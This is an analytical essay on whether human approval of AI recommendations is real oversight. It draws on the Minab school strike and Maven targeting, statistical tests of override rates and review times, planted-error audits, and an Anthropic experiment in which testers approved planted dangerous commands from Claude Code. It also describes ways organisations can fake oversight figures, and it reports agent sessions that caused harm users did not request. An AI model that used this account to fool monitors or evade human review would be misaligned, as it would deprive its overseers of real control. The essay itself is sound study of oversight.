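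The calculation also assumes that the reviews took place on the day of the strikes. Armies choose many targets years before a war, so people could have studied the first day's targets for months. The pace was also lower over the first 38 days, when, according to a White House figure Klare cites, more than 13,000 targets were struck, or about one every four minutes.

A similar argument about Gaza has the same problem. The Israeli Air Force said it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were reviewing targets at any one time, and finds it implausible that so few could keep up. With ten lawyers, each would have had nearly 17 minutes per target. That is uncomfortably short if the lawyer has to question the intelligence, but it may be enough to check a well-prepared file. Some targets, such as known rocket-launching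 sites, may also have passed review before the war. The officers' figure of 20 seconds is stronger evidence because it describes how long people actually took.

A senior targeting officer in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps estimated that an individual analyst could process about 80 potential targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, according to *Project Maven*, a page on a personal website. That would cut the time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. The source is weak, and "process" may refer to sorting possible targets long before anyone approves a strike.

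### How a school stayed on the target list

On the morning of 28 February, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count of 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

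The school had once been part of a naval compound belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite images that show a single compound in 2013 and a school with its own entrance, fenced off from the base, in 2016. The American target database still listed the building as part of the base in 2026.

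According to The Decoder, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, an American analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and government auditors had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

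Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in July that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" and asked why the analyst's concerns had gone unheeded. The letter relies on public reporting for the analyst's story, so it does not confirm it independently.

The value of repeated approvals depends on what each reviewer consulted. If five reviewers examine a bad target using separate evidence, and each has an even chance of noticing the mistake, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 32. If all five rely on the same database entry, they are likely to all miss it, no matter how many more reviewers the army adds. In the Minab case, the reviewers had years, so calculating the time per case would have revealed no problem.

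The military had later chances to catch the error. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this step before the first day of a new campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone started vetting them.

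CNN's reporting is more damaging to the commanders. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that military databases contained warnings about badly outdated intelligence on possible Iranian targets, and that senior commanders ignored the warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab adds that the warnings appeared in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets and called for staff to reverify the old intelligence.

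If this is right, the commanders did decide that striking quickly was worth the risk of using old data, but they decided this for the target list as a whole. The approval of this particular building was still nominal unless someone asked what stood there in 2026, and no published account identifies anyone who did. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September that the school was "clearly identifiable" and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

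The evidence that warnings were bypassed comes from anonymous sources, and the reports do not give the number of warnings or identify who dismissed them. But software can record when someone dismisses a warning. With access to those records, an inspector could count the targets that carried a warning and see how many were checked again before the strikes. Those counts would be much better evidence than the pace of the campaign.

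### Whether people, old data or AI caused the strike

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), the first detailed account of the causes, largely attributes the strike to human error rather than software. It cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said that the Revolutionary Guard complex would have been a "deliberate target", which staff select in advance, and would probably have come from a list that the United States had compiled over decades, while AI was mostly helping to find unknown or moving targets. Human analysts had missed the new walls and the separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information about the school. Officials also told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to human error in wartime.

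Albergotti's sources knew the usual procedure well, but much of the account describes what "would have" happened under it. For example, reviewers would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike and sent any anomaly for closer analysis by computer vision. The sources could not say whether anyone requested such an analysis for Minab. The article also appeared less than three weeks after the strike, before the military's investigator had submitted any findings.

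Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation had more evidence, because it cited officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike. The cuts had hollowed out the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, and staff relied on AI for work that used to take human analysts hours. Erfan's headline overstates the finding, because overreliance on AI was only one of the four contributing causes.

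EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, also reports that Maven recommended the school site as a target. This seems to contradict Albergotti's account, but both could be true if Maven drew on the old target list. Analysts could have entered the compound in the database long ago, and the software could have ranked it for attack in 2026.

Whether the mistake began with a person or a machine matters little in judging the approval, because the approver was supposed to catch a bad recommendation either way. An outdated entry explains why the school was on the list. Automation bias, or overreliance on AI, may help to explain why nobody removed it, but so may the rush to begin the war, and the published evidence does not show how much either contributed.

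Staff who counted on Maven to detect the problem would have been relying on a system poorly equipped to do so. CENTCOM, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office seem to have added the ability to question the underlying intelligence only after the strike. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to miss the school, because it can process far more information than people can. That may be true of a system set to search for schools, though a simple internet search would have helped too. But Maven's record at recognising objects is mixed. The Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Those tests may not reflect the 2026 version, and recognising a vehicle is a different task from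 noticing a new wall, but the results give no reason to drop the human check.

The people giving these explanations also have interests at stake, since officials who depend on Maven have reason to blame the data and commanders who approved the list have reason to blame the software. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, though he might have been expected to defend the program. He also described targeting as a neglected career in which posts were already hard to fill in 2017, a criticism that applies with or without AI.

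### Changes to target review

CENTCOM, the Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building's use is military or civilian. The military has added more publicly available information to the process and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a commander authorises a strike.

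These changes directly address the Minab failure. Public information would have revealed the school, and a proper refresh would have replaced the seven-year-old images. But Maven still cannot correct an outdated entry in the official database, so a mistake that one team discovers may still be there for the next team.

Flags also help only if people act on them. If CNN's sources are right, commanders had warnings before the strike and went ahead anyway. More flags could make matters worse if most are false alarms and staff get used to dismissing them. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, points to another weakness, which is that these systems are chains of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. When Maven checks a target that Maven has ranked, the check may rely on the same data that caused the error.

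Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill from members of Congress that would require the Pentagon to have "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons, except in missile defence. For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI.

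The verification rule is stricter than the approval requirement, but it might not have prevented the strike on the school. People had entered the building's record in the official target database by hand, so the database counted as a source that did not use AI, and it would have confirmed that the building was military. The rule would have worked only if commanders had checked something recent and separate from the database, such as new satellite images. If Petraeus is right that a human approved the Minab strike, the strike would have met the approval requirement.

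A separate provision in the House version of the annual defence bill would have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that supports or recommends the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* lists target development among the uses the provision covers. The guidelines would therefore cover systems such as Maven, which the existing directive on autonomous weapons largely leaves out. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

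### The unpublished inquiry

The military has most of the evidence needed to establish what the approvers did. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military knew almost at once that a missile had struck the school site. By 11 March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that investigators planned to interview everyone involved, from the planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued the next day that the reported use of outdated intelligence already showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

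A general from outside CENTCOM led the investigation and submitted findings to the command in April. Cohen's anonymous sources said that CENTCOM then restricted the interview material to a few officers. They also said that nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence, and called the omission unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. But a US official, also anonymous, told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay reflected failures going back years.

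In July, President Trump said he did not think there could be a conclusive report. That month, Kaine asked Hegseth to say by 14 August what stage the report had reached and who still had to sign it off.

Bloomberg reported on 15 October that the investigation had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) relayed the story. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report by early December, so the public still cannot tell who approved the strike on the school, what was on that person's screen, or how long they looked at it.

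## What approval times and override rates can and cannot show

An inspector who obtains an organisation's logs can usually work out how long each approver spent on each case and how often they overrode the machine. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists both among the things to check before accepting a claim that human oversight exists, but adds that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. A low rate is just as ambiguous, because an approver who rarely overrides the machine may be careless or may be carefully checking a machine that makes few mistakes.

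### How long a nominal approver can go unnoticed

Let e be the machine's error rate and c the approver's catch rate. Assume for now that a careful approver never rejects a correct recommendation. That approver overrides e × c of all cases, while a nominal approver overrides none. The chance that the careful approver shows no overrides in n cases is

(1 − ec)^n

To tell the two apart with 95 per cent confidence, the inspector needs enough cases to bring this chance down to 5 per cent. That takes about 3/(ec) cases, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

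The table assumes throughout that the approver catches half of the machine's errors. In the 400-a-day office, the machine is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, so the approver overrides 1 per cent of recommendations. The inspector then needs about 300 cases, which the office handles in less than a day. If the vendor improves the software until it is wrong in 0.05 per cent of cases, the inspector needs about 12,000 cases, or 30 working days.

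| Machine's error rate | Errors per 400-case day | Cases the inspector needs | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 300 | Less than 1 |
| 0.5% | 2 | 1,200 | 3 |
| 0.05% | 0.2 | 12,000 | 30 |
| 0.02% | 0.08 | 30,000 | 75 |

Nominal approval takes longer to detect when the machine is more accurate, but errors are also rarer, so the cases the inspector needs contain about six errors in every row of the table. A nominal approver lets all six through, while a careful one lets through about three. Letting six errors through in order to detect nominal approval may be acceptable if they are small overpayments, but not if they are strikes on the wrong building.

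Whether nominal approval can be detected therefore depends partly on how good the machine is. Someone reading an organisation's logs would detect it within a day if the software were mediocre, but could miss it for months if the software were excellent.

The calculation assumes that errors arrive independently. A software fault might produce 40 errors in one afternoon and none for the rest of the year, and a careful approver would then have a long record without overrides. The 5 per cent threshold means that about five in every 100 careful approvers would show no overrides in 300 cases. A record without overrides is a reason to look further, but it does not prove that the approver stopped deciding.

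Override counts are even less useful for distinguishing a careful approver from a careless one who sometimes refuses. At an error rate of 2 per cent, someone who catches half the errors overrides four cases a day on average, and someone who catches a quarter overrides two. The better approver would still log two or fewer overrides on about one day in four.

### Why the catch rate falls as the machine improves

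The catch rate in the table is fixed at 50 per cent, but it would probably fall as errors became rarer. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who weighs the time spent checking against the time lost later to missed errors. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes 600. Checking saves time overall only if the machine is wrong in more than about 0.85 per cent of cases. Above that error rate, a worker who minimises total time lets errors through in about 0.85 per cent of cases, however good the machine is.

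This makes it much harder for the inspector to use override rates to distinguish Lijo's worker from a nominal approver. If the machine is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, the worker catches errors in 1.15 per cent of all cases, and the inspector needs about 260 cases to tell the difference. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the worker catches errors in 0.15 per cent of all cases, and the inspector needs about 2,000. Below an error rate of 0.85 per cent, the worker stops checking and becomes a nominal approver, so there is no difference to detect, however many cases the inspector examines.

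Such a worker may be saving everybody time, but a rule that requires a decision on each case still applies when checking would take more time than it saves. Approvers also rarely bear all the consequences of a mistake. If the approver in Lijo's example counts only 60 of the 600 minutes because a claimant will bear the rest, checking doesn't seem worthwhile until the machine is wrong in 10 per cent of cases.

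Some experimental evidence links worse machines to better checking. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters who worked with low-quality AI learned to interact with it better and improved their performance. The more experienced recruiters drove this effect.

### What an override rate leaves out

An inspector often doesn't know the machine's error rate and can't infer it from the override rate, which depends on both how often the machine is wrong and what share of its errors the approver catches. An approver who reviews 400 cases a day and overrides 1 per cent of them may be catching half the errors of a machine that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, in which case four errors a day get through. The override rate would be the same if the machine were wrong 10 per cent of the time and the approver caught a tenth of its errors, but 36 errors a day would get through.

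Developers may also use the override rate to assess the machine. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording work shared between people and AI agents, treats persistent overrides as a sign of where the agent departs from human judgement. It separates overrides that refine the wording of a decision from those that replace the decision. Inspectors need the same distinction, because an approver who only corrects the grammar of every letter has a very high override rate but has not rejected any decisions.

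An audit of a sample of recommendations could measure the machine's error rate, but the sample must be large if the machine rarely makes errors. Lijo points out that it takes about 3/q audited cases, all of them correct, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below q. For a rate of 0.85 per cent that means 352 cases, and for 0.05 per cent about 6,000. The auditors would also have to be better at finding errors than the approvers they are checking.

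Real approvers also reject correct recommendations. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. People kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time when they were right and the AI disagreed, but adopted the AI's answer only 34 per cent of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. Given how often each situation arose, people overrode the AI in about 24 of every 100 cases, and the AI was right in 14 of those.

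Judges also override algorithms often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that judges in one study followed an algorithm's recommendations 70 per cent of the time.

If an approver rejects a share f of the correct recommendations, the override rate becomes

ec + (1 − e)f

Suppose the machine is wrong in 0.05 per cent of cases, and the approver catches half of the errors but also overrides 1 per cent of the correct recommendations. This approver overrides about four cases a day, and only about one override in 40 catches an error. Because mistaken overrides are so frequent, an inspector could easily notice if the approver stopped overriding altogether, since 300 cases without an override would be unusual. But if the approver started overriding 1 per cent of cases at random, the override rate would fall only from 1.02 to 1.00 per cent. An inspector would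 need several hundred thousand cases to detect that change, which is years of work for one office.

### Telling good judgement from a readiness to refuse

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate these possibilities. Psychologists use it to study how people make judgements from uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint sound was present. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to people who oversee AI. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how well someone detects errors, from response bias, which is how readily that person reports an error on given evidence. In the notation used here, sensitivity is

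d′ = z(c) − z(f)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(1%) is −2.33. An approver who rejects bad and good recommendations at the same rate has a sensitivity of zero. Three approvers in the 400-a-day office, where eight recommendations are bad and 392 are good, might have these daily averages:

| Approver | Bad recommendations rejected | Good recommendations rejected | Total overrides | Sensitivity (d′) |
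|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2.3 |
| Careful but more suspicious | 6 | 20 | 26 | 2.3 |
| Refuses 2% of files at random | 0.16 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The careful approver and the random one have the same override rate, although only the careful one can recognise a bad case. The suspicious approver overrides more than three times as often as the careful one but is no better at telling bad cases from good. This approver refuses on weaker evidence, and so catches two more errors a day but also makes 16 more mistaken refusals.

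*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that when AI models oversaw other systems' work, showing them a record of the steps behind a recommendation changed how much evidence of a problem they needed before rejecting it. An accuracy score alone would not reveal this shift, because accuracy can change either when an overseer gets better at spotting errors or when it becomes more suspicious.

The rarer errors are, the stronger the evidence an approver should need before refusing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the best threshold is the ratio of good cases to bad ones, multiplied by the ratio of the stakes in a good case to those in a bad one. If the stakes are equal and the machine is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, an approver should refuse only on evidence at least 49 times as likely in a bad case as in a good one. At an error rate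 of 0.05 per cent, the threshold rises to 1,999. If wrongly approving a bad case does 50 times as much harm as wrongly refusing a good one, these thresholds fall to about 1 and 40.

Some deference is therefore reasonable. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) likewise finds that the best strategy for a person working with a warning system is to be more willing to conclude that an alarm is justified when the system has raised one.

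Sensitivity is a better measure than the override rate, but the inspector must know which recommendations were wrong to calculate it. It is also unreliable when there are few errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution* notes that catch rates of 0 or 100 per cent are then common and make d′ infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a case to the number of errors caught and one case to the total number of errors, so eight catches out of eight become 8.5 out of 9, or 94 per cent. Even so, an approver who catches three of the six errors in a month could have a true catch rate anywhere between about 12 and 88 per cent.

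A reviewer can be attentive and still have low sensitivity, because they may be unable to detect the relevant cues. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as signal detection, make the ability to detect those cues a precondition.

### What the time on each case can show

Dividing staff hours by cases gives only an average, but many systems also record when an approver opened and approved each file. For the caseworker who reviews some files properly and approves the rest unread, the log would show about 95 files open for five minutes each and about 305 open for about a second. The average is still 72 seconds, but the inspector can now see which files the caseworker approved without review.

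Reading speed sets a minimum time for reviewing a case. An approver who has to read 1,000 words to decide a case needs four minutes at 250 words a minute, and two minutes even at 500. Someone who approves it after ten seconds has had time to read only about 80 words at the faster speed, so they cannot have read the whole file in that sitting.

The inspector should set this minimum low, because experts skip standard passages and the approver may have read the file the day before. It should cover only what every decision of that kind requires, since easy cases can rightly be approved quickly. The pattern of times can also help show whether the approver reads the files. A reader will usually take longer over 30 pages than over two, but the times of someone who only clicks will depend little on length.

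Complex work takes much longer to check than to read. Lijo cites tests by OpenAI in which experts took an average of 109 minutes to review AI output for tasks that took them 404 minutes to do themselves. An inspector who knows how long a job takes by hand could use such a ratio to estimate roughly how long a review should take, although the ratio will differ between kinds of work.

Very quick judgements also tend to be poor. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), people compared two texts and chose the one they thought a human had written. The fastest quarter of their choices, made in under 10.6 seconds, were close to random. Slower readers leaned slightly towards one type of text.

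Long approval times are much weaker evidence, because a file can stay open while the approver is at lunch. Even time spent working on a case may not improve the decision. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether sets of words shared a theme. Those who received a plain AI recommendation took 28.9 seconds per puzzle on average, while those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

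However, people who received a recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than people who worked without AI, and knowing more about the task did not prevent this. Their times and overall accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

Checking everything for the same length of time may be a poor strategy. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on, for example, borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses. A sensible reviewer may therefore spend two seconds on most answers and three minutes on a few.

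A log of which documents the approver opened can be more informative than the approval time. Lijo had an AI model check short financial briefs, some with one deliberately wrong figure, and recorded every source line the model looked up. When Lijo told the model that 3 per cent of drafts were wrong, although the true rate was 30 per cent, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and nine briefs went out with a wrong figure. In this part of the experiment, the model corrected the figure in all 20 reviews where it opened a line exposing the mistake, and all 16 errors it missed were in reviews where it opened no such line.

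People can miss errors even with the evidence in front of them, as the radiologists did when they followed wrong suggestions while looking at the mammogram. So if the log shows that an approver never opened the bank statements, they could not have found an error there during that review, but a record that they opened them doesn't show that they would have noticed one.

### Meeting the targets without deciding anything

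An organisation that expects an inspector to judge it on these figures can produce good ones without making any decisions. Its software can keep the "approve" button inactive for several minutes, or staff can leave files open while they do something else. Five approvers with 80 files each could fill an eight-hour day by keeping every file open for six minutes, without reading any of them.

Staff can produce overrides just as easily. A manager can tell them to refuse one file in 50, which would give them the same override rate as the careful approver in the table. They can also make small changes that count as overrides, or refuse a file and approve it when it comes back the next day. A quota of real refusals can harm the people affected. If the machine is recommending payments, about eight families a day wait for money they are owed, while nearly all of the machine's errors still get through.

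Good figures can also come from bad reviewing that nobody planned. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes overloaded reviewers who keep approving cases and reporting the same throughput, so the institution appears to function normally. Some judge submissions by the applicant's reputation or affiliation instead of the content. A reviewer who approves well-known firms and refuses unknown ones could have a believable override rate and varied review times without considering the content of their submissions.

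An inspector can look for signs of crude faking, such as refusals at regular intervals, several files open at once, or review times that cluster just above the required minimum. Logs recorded before the organisation knew about the inspection are more trustworthy than later ones. But an organisation that knows about these checks can vary its delays and choose its refusals at random.

### Whether the overrides fall on the bad cases

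A refusal quota cannot direct refusals to the bad recommendations unless somebody first works out which ones are bad, and the quota was meant to ensure that this work was done. Suppose two approvers have the same override rate of 2 per cent, and an auditor learns which eight of the day's 400 recommendations were bad. An approver who refuses files at random has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of catching four or more of the eight. One who catches half of all errors would miss all eight only once in 256 times. The auditor can therefore use the eight known errors to tell the two approvers apart.

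Researchers could make this kind of comparison at the child-protection hotline described earlier because they could recalculate the risk scores that a technical fault had distorted. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares reports for which staff saw similar scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 out of 20, staff sent almost 60 per cent of reports for investigation if the true score was higher than the displayed one, but only about 30 per cent of the others. If staff had blindly followed the displayed scores, they would have treated both groups alike.

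The recalculated score is only an algorithm's estimate, but the results of the investigations were consistent with it. In that range of scores, social workers offered services in more than half of the investigated cases where the displayed score had understated the risk, and in 15 per cent of the others. Staff were worse at spotting overstated risks, and did so clearly only among the highest scores.

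*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) shows how misleading the override rate can be without such a comparison. It studies bail judges in a large American city where an algorithm advises them whether to release defendants before trial. The study compares how often the defendants each judge released missed court or were arrested again with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Holding that share constant keeps lenient judges from looking unskilled just because they release more people.

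Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. Yet both groups overrode it at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seemed to differ in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the judges who did better than the algorithm gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

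The unskilled judges often disagreed with the algorithm, and their approvals could have come out differently, so these approvals were not nominal. But the recommendations they rejected were not reliably the bad ones, so the judges did not provide the safeguard that a human-approval rule is supposed to provide.

Finding out which recommendations were wrong was the hardest part of the study. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court. Depending on what is assumed about these defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 per cent. Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release people whom stricter judges would detain, and how those people behave helps to estimate how the detained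 defendants would have behaved.

A reviewer can also refuse a bad case for the wrong reason. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) collected 132 judgements of financial documents from people who review loan applications. Reviewers called 15 documents suspicious, but in three cases their reasons applied equally to the genuine version. They identified a concern that an actual edit supported in only 14 of the 132 judgements, including two in which they asked for more information. An auditor should therefore read the reasons for refusals as well as count the refusals.

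In some fields, people also disagree about what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues note that measuring how well an overseer detects unfair outputs requires first choosing a standard of fairness. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that a company must validate, because a plausible final output can hide an ineffective review.

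When a machine rarely makes mistakes, that validation takes a long time if it relies on naturally occurring errors. At an error rate of 0.05 per cent, an auditor would have to examine about 16,000 files to find eight bad recommendations, which would take more than 1,300 hours at five minutes a file. The auditor could avoid this search by planting bad recommendations for which the right answer is already known.

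## Testing approvers with planted errors

A planted error is a recommendation that a tester knows to be wrong and slips into the approver's ordinary queue. In a benefits office, the tester might plant a fraud finding against an invented claimant whose attached bank statements plainly show no fraud. If the approver rejects it, the tester records a catch. If the approver accepts it, the software records a miss and cancels the approval before a letter goes out or a payment stops.

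No log comes as close to the would-have-refused test, because the approver actually receives a bad case and either refuses it or doesn't.

### How many plants a test needs

Suppose a tester plants 20 errors and requires an approver to catch at least eight. An approver who catches 70 per cent of errors would fail this test about once in 780 attempts, and one who catches 10 per cent would pass it about once in 2,400.

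| Approver's true catch rate | Chance of catching at least 8 of 20 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 50% | 87% |
| 70% | 99.9% |

The test almost always distinguishes the best approvers from the worst, but an approver who misses 70 per cent of errors still passes nearly one time in four. To identify such approvers more reliably, a tester needs more planted errors or a higher pass mark. As with any catch rate, the tester must also count how often the approver rejects sound recommendations.

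If the machine in the office that handles 400 cases a day is wrong in 0.05 per cent of them, 20 real errors take about 40,000 cases, or 100 working days, to accumulate, and an auditor then has to find them. A tester who plants one error a day has 20 after 20 working days and 8,000 cases. But the approver then sees about six bad cases a week instead of one, and people search differently when there is more to find.

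### Dangerous commands in Claude Code

Anthropic ran a test of this kind on people supervising Claude Code, its programming agent, which traditionally asked the user's permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

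Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue would produce such a drop, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when each tester saw the command. If testers who tend to hurry got through more requests, their haste may explain some of the drop.

An automated check, in which a separate AI model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, leaving 110 that passed both reviews. Adding the testers' review after the automated check would therefore have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers did worse on the commands that the check missed, where human review is supposed to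 help most. They rejected 5 per cent of those, compared with 15 per cent (137 of 937) of the commands that it caught.

Figures from ordinary use also suggest that many people click without reading. Users approve 97 per cent of single permission requests, up from 93 per cent in an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most commands are safe, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. But when Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject 39 per cent. Plans arrive less often than single commands and are easier to compare with what the user wanted. Some rejections must reflect a change of mind or taste, so the 39 per cent figure doesn't measure how often users catch errors. It does show that users who approve nearly every command will still reject some plans.

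Many users have stopped answering the requests. By June 2026, nearly half of those active on the command-line version had written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

Anthropic published the experiment to justify a change to its product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt people less. It also reports that business customers who adopted the automated check produce about 25 per cent more code changes. The testers had no projects of their own at risk. A developer whose own database was at risk might have read more carefully, and would have known better which files mattered. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. The margin of error for this group is about two percentage points either way, but the rate among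 working developers could be higher or lower.

Evidence from real projects supports the experiment's result but is weaker. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to use, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

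The automated check became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans from 14 August, and in October the company announced that it would extend the change to most Claude apps. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The new default openly gives the decision to a machine, whereas the old one required human approval that stopped little. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the check had missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. It conceded that someone who carefully read every request would arguably be worse off with the check, but the planted commands showed that few people read that carefully.

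### Fake weapons on airport X-ray screens

Airports have used planted errors for at least 20 years, under the name threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to scans of passengers' bags, usually 1 to 4 per cent of them. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the machine shows at once whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. At many European airports, screeners whose catch rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

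Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They examined how many fake threats it takes to score an individual reliably, with reliability defined as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression, took about 125 fake threats per screener on average. A reliability of 0.8, which they recommend before a score affects someone's job, took 214.

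Those numbers are far above 20 because most of the airport's screeners catch most of the planted items, and distinguishing someone who catches 85 per cent from someone who catches 90 per cent takes much more evidence than distinguishing someone who catches 70 per cent from someone who catches 10 per cent. An inspector who only wants to know whether anyone is deciding needs fewer planted items.

Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. An earlier, smaller study had found such a link in one set of data but not in another, so this is the best evidence so far that scores on planted errors predict how well people catch real ones. However, it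 comes from a single airport, and screeners caught only 79 per cent of the real items, a lower share than of the planted ones, so a planted-error score can rank approvers fairly well and still overstate how many real errors they catch.

### Why people miss rare targets

Airports also plant fake threats to keep screeners alert. In an experiment with simulated baggage, cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people were four times as likely to miss a target when 1 per cent of bags contained one as when half did.

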